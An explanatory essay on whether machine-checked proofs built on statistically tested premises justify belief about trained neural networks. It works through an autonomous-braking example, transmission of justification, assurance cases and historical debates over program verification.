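# Whether formal proofs from tested premises justify beliefs about neural networks

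## Proofs, tests and justified belief about a trained network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a stated requirement. Chip designers do it routinely, and programmers have done it for operating systems. More recently, researchers have tried it on neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and machine translation. The difficulty is that some of the premises these proofs start from are supported only by tests, in which someone ran the network many times and counted the failures. A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from such premises, but philosophers, verification researchers and AI alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems do what people intend) disagree about how far anyone should then believe the conclusion.

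### Networks and specifications

A neural network is, mathematically, a long formula. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with a tiny example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which doubles a number x, adds 1, and returns the result, or 0 if the result is negative. A network that recognises pedestrians works the same way, but it takes in every pixel of a photograph and chains together an enormous number of these steps. The constants in the formula (the 2 and the 1 above) are the network's weights. In training, an automatic procedure rather than a person sets the weights, adjusting them repeatedly until the formula gives mostly right answers on a large collection of examples, so engineers can print out every weight and still not know how the network tells a pedestrian from a lamp post.

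A specification is a formal statement of what a system must do. For ordinary software, it can describe the whole task. In 1949, Alan Turing proved that a small routine computed factorials, which was possible because the factorial already had a mathematical definition. Nobody has such a definition for pedestrians, cats, or a correct translation from English to Hindi. "We cannot mathematically define such tasks," Albarghouthi writes, and that is why people use neural networks for them.

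Verification researchers therefore specify only parts of the task. Each specification sets a condition on the input and a condition on the output, and requires that every input meeting the first produce an output meeting the second. For an image classifier, the specification might be that no brightness change up to some small limit alters the label on a given photograph. For a network that steers aircraft away from each other, one published specification requires the network to give "do nothing" a score below 1,500 when the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away. Lower scores are better in this system.

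*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) recommends getting around the missing definitions by specifying the car's behaviour instead of the network's. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write in mathematics and doesn't mention pixels. This is sensible advice, but it moves the difficulty elsewhere, because any proof about the car now needs a premise about how well the network detects objects.

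### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof assistant is a programming language for mathematics. The user writes a statement and its proof as code, and a program called the proof checker, or kernel, verifies every step. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) explains that designers keep the kernel small so that outsiders can audit it.

This works even for very large proofs. In November 2026 L. Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory, as 175,187 files of code for the proof assistant Lean, with no accompanying paper. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, describes compiling the whole archive, which took 52 hours, and inspecting the result. The theorem was the standard statement of the hypothesis, and its proof rested on three axioms that Lean's mathematical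 library uses throughout. Schiller could establish this without understanding the steps between the axioms and the theorem.

Schiller distinguishes three questions: whether the statement follows from the axioms by the rules of logic, whether the checking software works properly, and whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means. A checked proof settles the first if the software is sound, but human readers must still judge the third. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that a definition may differ from the intended one. A theorem's conditions may also be impossible to satisfy, in which case the theorem is true but applies to nothing. For example, the checker would accept a theorem about cars that are both moving and stationary.

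Lean also lets users add their own axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* cautions that a theorem that uses an added axiom holds only relative to that axiom. An engineer could therefore add "this network misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000" as an axiom, or state it as a hypothesis of the theorem, and the kernel would accept every valid step that followed. The kernel can't check whether the network meets that rate on a road.

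In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2013) distinguishes logic doubt, which concerns the reasoning in a safety argument, from epistemic doubt, which concerns its premises and their interpretation. Machine checking can remove nearly all logic doubt but does not reduce epistemic doubt. Rushby's example is a formally verified version of the ontological argument, a medieval proof that God exists. The derivation is correct, but it will convince few atheists because they will question the premises.

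### Three kinds of premise

Some premises about a network can be calculated directly from its weights. The brightness specification is an example, because the photograph and the formula are fixed and the rest is arithmetic, though a lot of it. The photograph has infinitely many slightly brighter and darker versions, so verification programs apply the formula to whole sets of inputs at once. If the program finishes and reports success, the premise is as secure as any other calculation.

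Other premises concern how the network behaves in use. A miss rate depends on both the weights and the operating conditions, meaning the situations in which the network is used and how often each occurs. Anyone with the weights can compute the network's output for any image, but no formula identifies the images that contain an obstacle or gives their frequency on a wet road in November, so the engineers have to test. A premise that rests on testing or observation is an empirical premise.

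Other premises concern the world around the network, such as brakes, tyres, computer hardware and other drivers. Verification has long relied on premises of this kind. For seL4, an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts and that people run it within its operating conditions. Rushby suggests making such premises as modest as the proof allows. A car's maximum stopping distance, for example, is easier to defend than a full simulation of its brakes. Engineers can also use physics to support such premises. A theory of friction helps explain why a brake that worked in 500 tests should work in the 501st, but there is usually no comparable theory for the network.

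### Justification and its transmission

Justification is whatever makes it reasonable to believe a claim. Many philosophers use "warrant" to mean much the same thing. A justified belief can be false, as when someone trusts a reliable thermometer that has just failed for the first time. Justification also comes in degrees. When the degree matters, one can express belief as a probability, called a credence, so 95% credence in a claim leaves 5% doubt.

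People constantly acquire justification by reasoning from one claim to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) describes Ted, who checks the weather app on his phone, sees that it is −30°C, and concludes that he has never been out in such cold. The phone has no record of Ted's life. His justification for the conclusion comes from his justification for believing the temperature, together with his knowledge that the one implies the other. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, call this transmission. Their main formal condition for it is that Ted has justification for the conclusion *because* he has it for the premise.

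Transmission failure occurs when a valid argument has a justified premise, but that justification does not carry over to the conclusion. Suppose Jessica and Jocelyn are indistinguishable twins. Someone sees a girl who looks like Jessica, concludes that she is Jessica, and infers that she is not Jocelyn. The inference is valid, but the girl's looks support "this is Jessica" only for a person who already has some other reason to rule out Jocelyn, so the argument adds nothing to that reason. Transmission failure is compatible with closure, which is weaker than the principle that justification always transmits. Under closure, anyone who has justification for a premise also has justification, from some source, for what they know the premise entails.

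### The braking example

Suppose a car uses a trained network to detect obstacles and a conventional program to brake when the network reports one. In 3,000 independent trials, each with a real obstacle, the network misses none. The engineers want to know how often the car will hit something, and they write down three premises. All figures in this example are invented.

- Premise A: in encounters like the trials, the network misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000. Credence: about 95%.
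- Premise B: every detection leads to a stop in time. Credence: 98%.
- Premise C: encounters on the road resemble the trials, closely enough for the miss rate to carry over. Credence: 97%.

The conclusion is that at most 1 road encounter in 1,000 ends in a collision. A collision happens only if the car misses an obstacle or detects it but stops too late. Premise B rules out late stops, so collisions are at most as frequent as misses. Premise A limits misses to 1 in 1,000 for encounters like the trials, and premise C extends that limit to the road. A proof checker would accept this derivation at once. A more realistic version, with equations for the car's motion, would take longer to write, but it too would remove only the engineers' doubt about the logic, not their doubts about A, B and C. The "1 in 1,000" is a frequency of collisions, while the percentages measure belief. The credence in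 the conclusion need not equal any of the three percentages, because the doubts about the premises combine.

Premise A is about the network's behaviour in use. Premises B and C are about the world, B about brakes and tyres and C about what the roads are like. None of the listed premises comes from the network's weights.

The 95% takes some calculation. Write p for the miss rate, and suppose that before the trials the engineers treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This starting assumption is a uniform prior. If the miss rate is p, the chance of 3,000 detections in a row is (1 − p)^3000. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence in the light of evidence, then spreads the engineers' belief over the possible values of p in proportion to that chance. The area under the curve (1 − p)^3000 is 1/3001, so the revised density is 3001 × (1 − p)^3000, and the share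 of it lying between 0 and 0.001 is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3001 = 1 − 0.999^3001 ≈ 1 − 0.050 = 0.95.

Statisticians who avoid priors get nearly the same figure from the Rule of Three, but they interpret it differently. After n trials with no failures, 3/n is approximately an upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate. Here that is 3/3000, or 1 in 1,000. If the true miss rate were higher than that, a run of 3,000 trials with no misses would occur less than 5% of the time. This is a probability of the test results given a miss rate, but the engineers want the probability of a miss rate given the test results.

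According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, the 95% in a 95% confidence interval is how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true value over very many studies, if all the assumptions behind them were correct. To assign a probability to one particular interval, a statistician also needs a prior. People often treat the 95% as that probability. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this mistake the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and traces it to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards.

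The prior can greatly affect the final credence, even when the trials and the confidence bound are the same. An engineer who has had bad experiences with this type of network might start out 99% sure that it misses 1 obstacle in 500, and give the remaining 1% to a rate of 1 in 2,000. The perfect run is about 90 times more likely at the better rate (22.3% against 0.25%), so it raises this engineer's credence in premise A from 1% to only about 48%.

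The uniform prior is not a neutral choice either. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that it places half its probability on failure rates above 50%, which hardly anyone believes about a product that has reached testing. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-rays caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The Rule of Three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. A prior that takes account of the old agent's known risk, 15 in 10,000, lowers the corresponding Bayesian bound to 0.11%. The choice of prior also affects premise A. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for such cases, would turn the same 3,000 trials into a credence of about 98.6% instead of 95%. The 95% therefore depends on a starting assumption as well as on the trials, and someone who rejects the assumption may reasonably reject the number.

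Engineers do build formal proofs on tested premises. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, studied automatic emergency braking with an off-the-shelf object detector in a driving simulator. They grouped their data by the state of the car, such as its distance from the obstacle, put a confidence interval around each group's detection rate, and widened the intervals to allow for variation within groups. A model checker, a program that works through all the possible behaviours of a mathematical model, then computed bounds on the probability of a collision. In a variant where they had set the true detection rates themselves, the bounds contained the car's actual safety record. Without the widening, the bounds contained it only when the groups were very small. The theorem that the method is cautious enough assumes that the widening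 covers the real variation, and the evidence for this assumption is that it largely held in the case studies.

Premise C has a counterpart too. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) verify a vision-based system using data from one environment, then estimate the probability that a new environment falls within the range their model allows for. They report a nested probability, stating with a given confidence in the model that the system is safe with at least a given probability. They build the model from confidence intervals but deliberately use Bayesian credence for the new environment. Their method at least assigns a probability to premise C, which most guarantees of this kind assume.

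There are four main views on whether a proof like the braking proof justifies belief in its conclusion. Many epistemologists hold that justification for the premises of a valid argument normally carries over to its conclusion, so evidence for A, B and C is evidence about collisions. Some critics of verification hold that a proof applies only to a mathematical description, not to the running car. Others think that a good enough record of measurements can support a premise like A even if nobody can explain the network, while some researchers think that only understanding what the weights compute can support it. These groups disagree on three questions: how doubts about separate premises add up in the conclusion, whether test results support a premise beyond the tested cases, and whether treating those results as evidence already assumes the conclusion.

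## The view that a valid proof passes on the justification of its premises

It would be hard to make sense of an engineer who accepted premises A, B and C, agreed that the braking proof was valid, and then said there was no reason to think collisions would be rare. The engineer has evidence for the premises and knows that if they are all true, the conclusion is true too. Many epistemologists would say that this person already has evidence for the conclusion and is refusing to use it.

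### The conditions for transmission

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the conditions exactly. A person's justification for a claim p, resting on evidence e, transmits to another claim q if and only if:

1. the person has justification for p from e;
2. the person knows that q is deducible from p;
3. the person has justification for q in virtue of conditions 1 and 2.

The claim p can be several premises joined together. In the braking example, p is "A and B and C", q is the claim that at most 1 road encounter in 1,000 ends in a collision, and e is the record of the 3,000 trials plus whatever supports B and C.

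Deleting "in virtue of conditions 1 and 2" from the third condition leaves closure. The braking proof would satisfy closure even if all the justification for its conclusion came from years of accident records. Engineers who spend months on a proof hope that the proof itself will provide some of that justification.

In an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright, Jones unknowingly ate a large risotto of poisonous toadstools three hours ago. This is evidence that Jones has absorbed a lethal quantity of the toxin, and from that, given some background knowledge, it follows that Jones will shortly die. The justification for predicting the death, which nobody has observed, comes from the justification for the claim about the toxin.

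Only the second of these two inferences is deductive. Jones might have vomited in time, so the risotto supports the claim about the toxin without proving it. The deduction passes that imperfect support on to the prediction without adding to it. If the toadstools turn out to have been harmless, both beliefs lose their support. Similarly, the 3,000 trials support premise A without proving it, and the braking proof can pass on only as much support as the trials and the other evidence provide.

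The three conditions allow any kind of evidence, whether it comes from a weather app, a risotto, or tests on a network that nobody understands. This is the main attraction of the view when it is applied to trained networks. Ted, in the earlier example, doesn't need to know how his phone gets the temperature. Someone who thinks that test results can't support a conclusion through a proof needs to explain why the phone's reading can.

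In *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference*, Wright gives a more general reason to believe in transmission. He calls an argument cogent if a person could learn that its conclusion is true by getting warrant for the premises and then reasoning from them. If warrant never transmitted, no argument would be cogent. Deduction would only show people what they were already committed to, and surveyors, navigators and accountants would learn nothing from their calculations.

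Wright says only that warrants transmit "sometimes (usually?)". Whether they do depends on the evidence as well as the argument. The argument about the identical twins doesn't transmit warrant when the evidence is the girl's face, but it does when the evidence is her passport. So the braking proof could pass on the justification from one set of tests but not from another.

### Conclusions that people already had reason to believe

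A proof can also add justification for a conclusion that people already had evidence for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a passenger on a train to Edinburgh who sees the station sign at Newcastle at 16:00. Five minutes later, the ticket inspector says that the train is not yet in Scotland. The passenger can deduce that the train has not reached Edinburgh, which the sign had already shown. The deduction still provides additional justification, because a passenger who had slept through Newcastle could have relied on the inspector alone. In the toadstool case, by contrast, the deduction provides justification for the first time.

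Additional justification can also make an existing belief more secure. If only one of the 5,000 tickets in a fair lottery belongs to someone born in 1970, then before anyone knows the winner, it is already 99.98% likely that the winner was not born that year. Seeing 1980 as the birth year in the winner's passport would further justify that belief.

If the car is a new design, the braking proof may give the engineers their first justification for thinking that collisions will be rare. If the car has already driven around one city for two years without hitting anything, the proof gives them a further justification, which would still hold if they learned that someone had falsified the city's records. A critic therefore can't dismiss the proof just because everyone already thought the car was safe.

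A proof can pass on justification without persuading everyone. Some philosophers once proposed that an argument transmits justification only if it could move a doubter to believe its conclusion. Most now reject this, because an argument's power to persuade varies with the audience. A regulator who distrusts the company's test reports may not be persuaded by the braking proof, even though the engineers who ran the tests have good reason to accept it.

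### Relying on a proof checker

The short version of the braking proof is easy to follow, so the engineers can meet the second condition by reading it. A version that included the braking program and the equations for the car's motion might run to 100,000 lines. The engineers would check that version with a proof checker, and would believe that the conclusion follows because the checker accepted the proof. Their justification would then seem to depend on experience in two ways, through the tests and through their reasons for trusting the computer.

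Philosophers debated this question after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in the 1970s to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They assumed that some map needs five colours and took the smallest such map. It must contain at least one configuration from a list of more than a thousand, and each configuration leads to a contradiction. The list was too long to work through in practice without a computer.

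In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians would have to change their concept of proof. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Traditionally, a proof convinces people, can be put into a formal language, and is surveyable, meaning a person can go through it. The four-colour proof was not surveyable. Mathematicians trusted it because they trusted the computers, and that trust depended on "a complex set of empirical factors". Tymoczko concluded that running the programs was a kind of experiment, and that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem mathematicians knew from experience.

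Appel remembered an early talk about the proof where listeners over forty could not be convinced that a computer's proof was correct, while those under forty could not be convinced that 700 pages of hand calculations were.

The younger group had a point, and several replies to Tymoczko made a similar one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that calculation has an empirical side, but observed that this is just as true when people calculate. Paul Teller thought that Tymoczko had confused a proof with checking a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that Teller can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem was known partly from experience, but denied that this made it less certain, since a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

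Writing about computer proof in 1998, Tyler Burge went further and argued that people can know such results without relying on experience as evidence. His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of warrant, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains. People have justification, in Burge's narrow sense, when they can cite reasons for a belief, but they can also be entitled to a belief without being able to cite any. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement*, a person may not understand or recognise the facts that entitle them to a belief.

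Memory is the easiest case. A mathematician on page 40 of a proof relies on having proved something on page 3, and people don't regard this as an experiment on the mathematician's memory. According to Malmgren (2006), Burge holds that someone who proves a result by pure reasoning and later remembers it still has the same kind of warrant for believing it. On his view, a colleague who hears the result from that person also has this kind of warrant, if all goes well. Burge extended this account to computers.

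The engineers need a reliable proof checker, but they don't need to settle whether a checker that presumably believes nothing, unlike a colleague, can have warrant to pass on. Their conclusion about collisions depends on experience anyway, because its premises do, and the second condition requires only that they know the proof is valid, however they come to know it. Reliability also matters to Burge, who holds, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, that warrant depends on a method being reliable in normal circumstances.

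Proof checkers do well by this standard because they are small and other people can rerun them. Still, information about the checker can undermine the justification a proof provides. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* describes someone who reasons perfectly to a theorem but knows that their coffee contains a drug that causes terrible errors in reasoning. At least some of the justification then fails to reach the conclusion. If the engineers learned of a serious bug in the checker, they would be in the same position until someone fixed it and reran the proof.

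Some mathematicians dislike computer proofs for another reason. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) mentions that a proof can leave people dissatisfied because it gives little insight into why a result is true. This is a fair complaint about the proof as an explanation, but a proof can pass on the justification of its premises without explaining its conclusion. One can have excellent reasons to believe that four colours are enough without knowing why.

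### The classification of finite simple groups

Tymoczko worried about a proof with a thousand configurations. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof that is far beyond anyone's ability to survey. The theorem concerns groups, which are collections of transformations such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as molecules break down into atoms, and the theorem lists all the finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

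Mathematicians had accepted this proof partly on trust. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, use its history to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), mathematicians prematurely announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, and they filled a remaining gap only in 2004, with a 1,221-page paper.

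Over 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff wrote about 43.1 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. Reading the code at one line a second, without sleeping, would take a person about 499 days.

The work also exposed errors in the published proof. Most were small, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that the team had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu traces it to a false claim in a 1986 argument by John Walter. The counterexample is the group PSL₂(49), built from two-by-two matrices over a number system with 49 elements. Axiom's team worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to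 get around the problem, and proved a new theorem in the process.

Mathematicians had therefore believed a true theorem for forty years partly because of a false step. They had good reasons to believe it, since many experts had worked on the proof and nobody had found a missing group. But the second condition for transmission requires knowing that the conclusion follows, and at that step in the published argument it didn't. Although the checked proof is much harder to read than the original, it is much better evidence that the theorem follows from the axioms.

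Length is therefore no longer much of an obstacle. A month earlier Anthropic had published a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took its AI model Claude 11 days, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026). Confirming that the formal statement of the classification is the intended one is still a substantial job, because the list contains 26 exceptional groups and several infinite families, and an error in one definition would change the theorem.

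The braking proof is tiny by comparison. Once a checker has accepted it, the engineers' doubt about its logic is negligible beside their 5% doubt about premise A.

### Safety cases as proofs from plausible premises

Rushby's distinction between epistemic doubt, which concerns the premises, and logic doubt, which concerns the reasoning, is a practical version of the first two conditions. The proof checker handles the second condition, so people can spend their time on the first. An atheist has no justification for the premises of the formally verified proof of God's existence, so the proof passes none on to its conclusion. The engineers have evidence for each of their premises, so their proof can pass on justification.

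Rushby proposed using proof software for the whole argument of a safety case, including the parts that have no formal theory. Where the argument relies on expert opinion, the author adds a step whose rule amounts to "because an expert says so" and records the expert's reasons in a comment. Reviewers can then experiment with the argument, for example by deleting a premise to see which step fails. In the braking proof, deleting premise C breaks the step from the trials to the road, and deleting premise B breaks the step from detecting an obstacle to stopping in time.

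Rushby later developed this idea into a method called Assurance 2.0 with the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they interpret an assurance case as a logical proof whose premises are "reasonable or plausible" instead of certain, so the conclusion is reasonable or plausible too. The philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the name "natural language deductivism" to criticize this approach, on the grounds that ordinary arguments don't work this way. Bloomfield and Rushby use the name with pride and reply that an assurance case is not an ordinary argument.

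In their method the argument forms a tree, with evidence at the bottom and the main safety claim at the top. People accept the evidence steps because of what someone observed, and the reasoning steps because they understand the explanation attached to each one. The argument is valid if the top claim follows from the premises, whatever the claims mean, and sound if the premises are also true. Nobody can be certain that the premises are true, so the developers aim for a very well justified belief that they are.

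The developers add evidence to the tree by first recording what they measured and then arguing for what it means. For example, they record that the network detected all 3,000 obstacles, and interpret this to mean that it misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000. That interpretation requires a theory of statistical testing and a reason to think that the theory applies to these trials.

Separating the stages can expose mistakes in the measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, discuss a case in which the evidence is that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures. For example, a network that misses one obstacle in ten would detect 3,000 obstacles in about 3,333 attempts. The claim should have been that the system passed N tests in succession and that the testers saw no other failures.

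They also want evidence that distinguishes a claim c from its opposite. One measure they recommend for evidence e is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. It is close to 1 for strong evidence and close to 0 for useless evidence. For the sceptical engineer in the braking example, who considered only two possible miss rates, the perfect run of 3,000 trials scores about 0.98. That engineer nevertheless ended up with only 48% credence in premise A. Strong evidence is therefore not enough to make a premise plausible, and Bloomfield and Rushby assess confidence separately.

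### Indefeasibility

*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes its standard for a well-justified belief from epistemology. The argument starts with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet she doesn't seem to know the time. A safety reviewer would say that she should have considered whether the clock was working.

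Some epistemologists therefore require a justification to be indefeasible, meaning it has no defeaters. A defeater is a claim that would leave the belief unjustified if the person accepted it, such as "the clock has stopped".

This requirement is too strict if taken literally. Suppose a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to the witness, Tom's mother is saying that Tom is away and that his identical twin is in the library. Her statement would be a defeater, but she has dementia, there is no twin, and Tom did steal the book. Defeaters can themselves have defeaters, with no obvious end to the series. Rushby departs from the epistemologists here and settles for a practical version, which requires developers to have dealt with objections so thoroughly that they can't imagine any new information that would change their assessment.

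This standard allows for incomplete tests. The 3,000 trials can't exclude a miss rate of 1 in 900, but this limitation is known, and the engineers can run more trials to gain confidence. Rushby calls such a limitation a graduated defeater. He calls a problem that destroys the value of the evidence a noetic defeater. For example, the car on the road might be running a newer version of the network than the one in the trials, or the testers might have used the network's own output to decide whether an obstacle was present. More trials would not help with either problem. Developers have to rule out noetic defeaters, but they only have to manage graduated ones.

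One objection is that nobody can list the unknown unknowns. Rushby replies that a demanding standard is useful because it forces developers to argue that they have thought of everything. A good case should also make frivolous objections quick to dismiss, because it will already contain the answers.

This is reasonable, but whether developers can say "we cannot imagine any" depends on them as well as on the system. A team that knows little about how its network works may think of few defeaters for that reason. Bloomfield and Rushby's partial remedy is to have a different team build a case that the system is unsafe. That should help with a lack of imagination, but less when neither team knows how the network works.

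### Why "strongly suggest" is not enough

Many assurance cases contain steps in which the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim above them. People often reason this way, usually without harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a good argument of this type passes on part of the justification for its premises, while a deductive argument can pass on all of it. Bloomfield and Rushby could presumably have accepted arguments that pass on only part.

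Bloomfield and Rushby reject steps in which the subclaims don't entail the claim. They argue that such a step is either a fallacy or missing a subclaim, and that the missing subclaim may be the one that conceals a safety flaw. Rushby adds that people who accept such steps have no criterion for how close to deductive a step has to be.

An aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings might each be safe but dangerous in combination, so the safety of the parts doesn't imply the safety of the aeroplane. By contrast, if a system has three parts that work one after another and take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, it follows that the system responds within 10 milliseconds, provided that the connections between the parts add no more than 1 millisecond. Bloomfield and Rushby call a proviso like this a side-claim. Logically it is one more premise, because "if the side-claim holds, then the subclaims imply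 the claim" is equivalent to "the side-claim and the subclaims together imply the claim".

Premise C is a side-claim in this sense. Without it, the braking argument would be that the network missed nothing in 3,000 trials and the brakes work, which strongly suggests that the car will rarely hit anything. Many people would accept that. A deductive version must include the premise that the road resembles the trials, and a reviewer can then ask how many trials took place at night in the rain.

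Rushby emphatically rejects the view, held by some authors, that assurance arguments are too complex and uncertain to be deductive, and places the uncertainty in the evidence for the premises instead. A typical argument lists the hazards a system faces and shows that the developers have dealt with each one. To be deductive, it needs a premise that the list is complete, supported by evidence about how carefully people searched for hazards.

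A related objection from the philosophy of science is that if even physical laws have endless exceptions, perhaps no reasoning step about the real world can be deductive. For example, a metal bar expands in proportion to its change in temperature, unless something rigid encases it, or someone is hammering one end flat, and so on indefinitely. Rushby again answers that we should state the assumptions, then provide evidence that they are sufficient for the particular system.

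Anyone can make any argument deductive by adding the premise "if the subclaims are true, then so is the claim", but the new premise will be exactly as doubtful as the original inference. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend something similar for unfinished cases, a side-claim that amounts to "something missing here" and has no evidence behind it. Insisting on deduction therefore need not reduce the total doubt, but it does put all of the doubt into the premises, where reviewers can see it and developers can look for evidence. That is an advantage, although it leaves open how doubtful the conclusion is when several premises are doubtful.

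Bloomfield and Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 in 2020 partly because existing assurance cases coped badly with autonomous systems driven by machine learning. But their 2024 paper concentrates on conventional systems such as flight controls, and in it they require a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which a trained network does not meet. This requirement concerns what can support a premise, and the deductive method doesn't depend on it. Engineers who think 3,000 trials are enough to support premise A could use the same tree, with the same side-claims, and reach the same conclusion about collisions.

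## The view that a proof concerns a description and not the running system

The engineers in the braking example want to know how a car will behave, but a proof checker only processes formulas. Some critics of verification conclude that a proof can't show them this. Critics first made this objection in the 1980s, about ordinary computer programs, and a bad-tempered argument followed.

### Smith and the moon

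On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat did not believe the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected its own signals reflected off the rising moon.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) sees no reason to think that a proof that the warning program was correct would have prevented the false alarm. People write a program and its specification using the same simplified model of the world. The designers' model left out the moon, so the program could have met its specification and still reported missiles.

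Smith thinks computer scientists should say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because a proof about a program shows only that two formal descriptions agree. For example, a factoring program could provably meet the specification "given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C" and still return 1 and 14 when given 14. If the specification is then changed so that neither answer may be 1, the program might return −1 and −14.

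A quick trial would catch that mistake. Smith worries more about the relation between the model and the world, for which "we have no theory". Only real use tests this relation, because simulations are built on models too. Smith observes that people accept most programs because the programs have worked for a long time where they are needed, and that a proof is at best additional insurance.

The engineers are in a fairly good position here because their 3,000 trials tested the network against real obstacles, though only where the trials took place.

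### Fetzer's argument and the replies

In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) reached the stronger conclusion that a general and completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance by proof is "not even a theoretical possibility". He distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are causal models of those structures. He argues that people can prove things about an algorithm, as they can about a triangle, but can learn what a running program does only from experience, because it is a physical process.

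Fetzer mainly criticized the computer scientist Tony Hoare. Rapaport's bibliography *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012) reproduces Hoare's claim that all the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" can in principle be deduced from its text. The logician Jon Barwise's quotation of this sentence in a mathematics journal lacked those four words, and a reader complained. Barwise replied that the words don't settle the matter. If "environment" means the physical surroundings, Fetzer is right and the deduction is impossible. If it means a mathematical description of the surroundings, the deduction is possible, but it is only as useful as the description is accurate.

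Ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) responded in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and denied that anyone in the field had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer called them "The Gang of Ten" and replied that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had promised one. He added that his point was only that people should not pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance, which left little to dispute. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is Smith's view almost word for word.

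Other replies addressed the argument itself. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young accepted that a physical logic gate doesn't always behave like the mathematical function it implements. They thought the difference was too small to matter, and that anyone who denied the connection would have to deny that physics is possible. Barwise argued similarly in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that nobody can prove that a mathematical model fits the world, but that this is true of all applied mathematics, and people still have good reasons to trust many models. He accused both sides of sometimes confusing a model with the thing modelled, which he called the Fallacy of Identification.

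Barwise also thought that some models deserve more trust than others. Engineers design computers to behave like their mathematical descriptions, so those descriptions are unusually good. Descriptions of the computer's surroundings and users are much worse. Barwise wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" next to modelling a user's beliefs and desires.

McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, suggested writing two specifications for any program that interacts with the world. For an air traffic control program, the first would cover only inputs and outputs, for example that the program clears an aeroplane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The second would require the aeroplanes to land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, working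 radios, obedient pilots, and no stray aircraft. Given a theory of all these things, one can prove that any program meeting the first specification also meets the second. The braking proof has the same structure. It connects what the network and the braking program do to what happens on the road, and premises B and C are its theory of brakes and roads.

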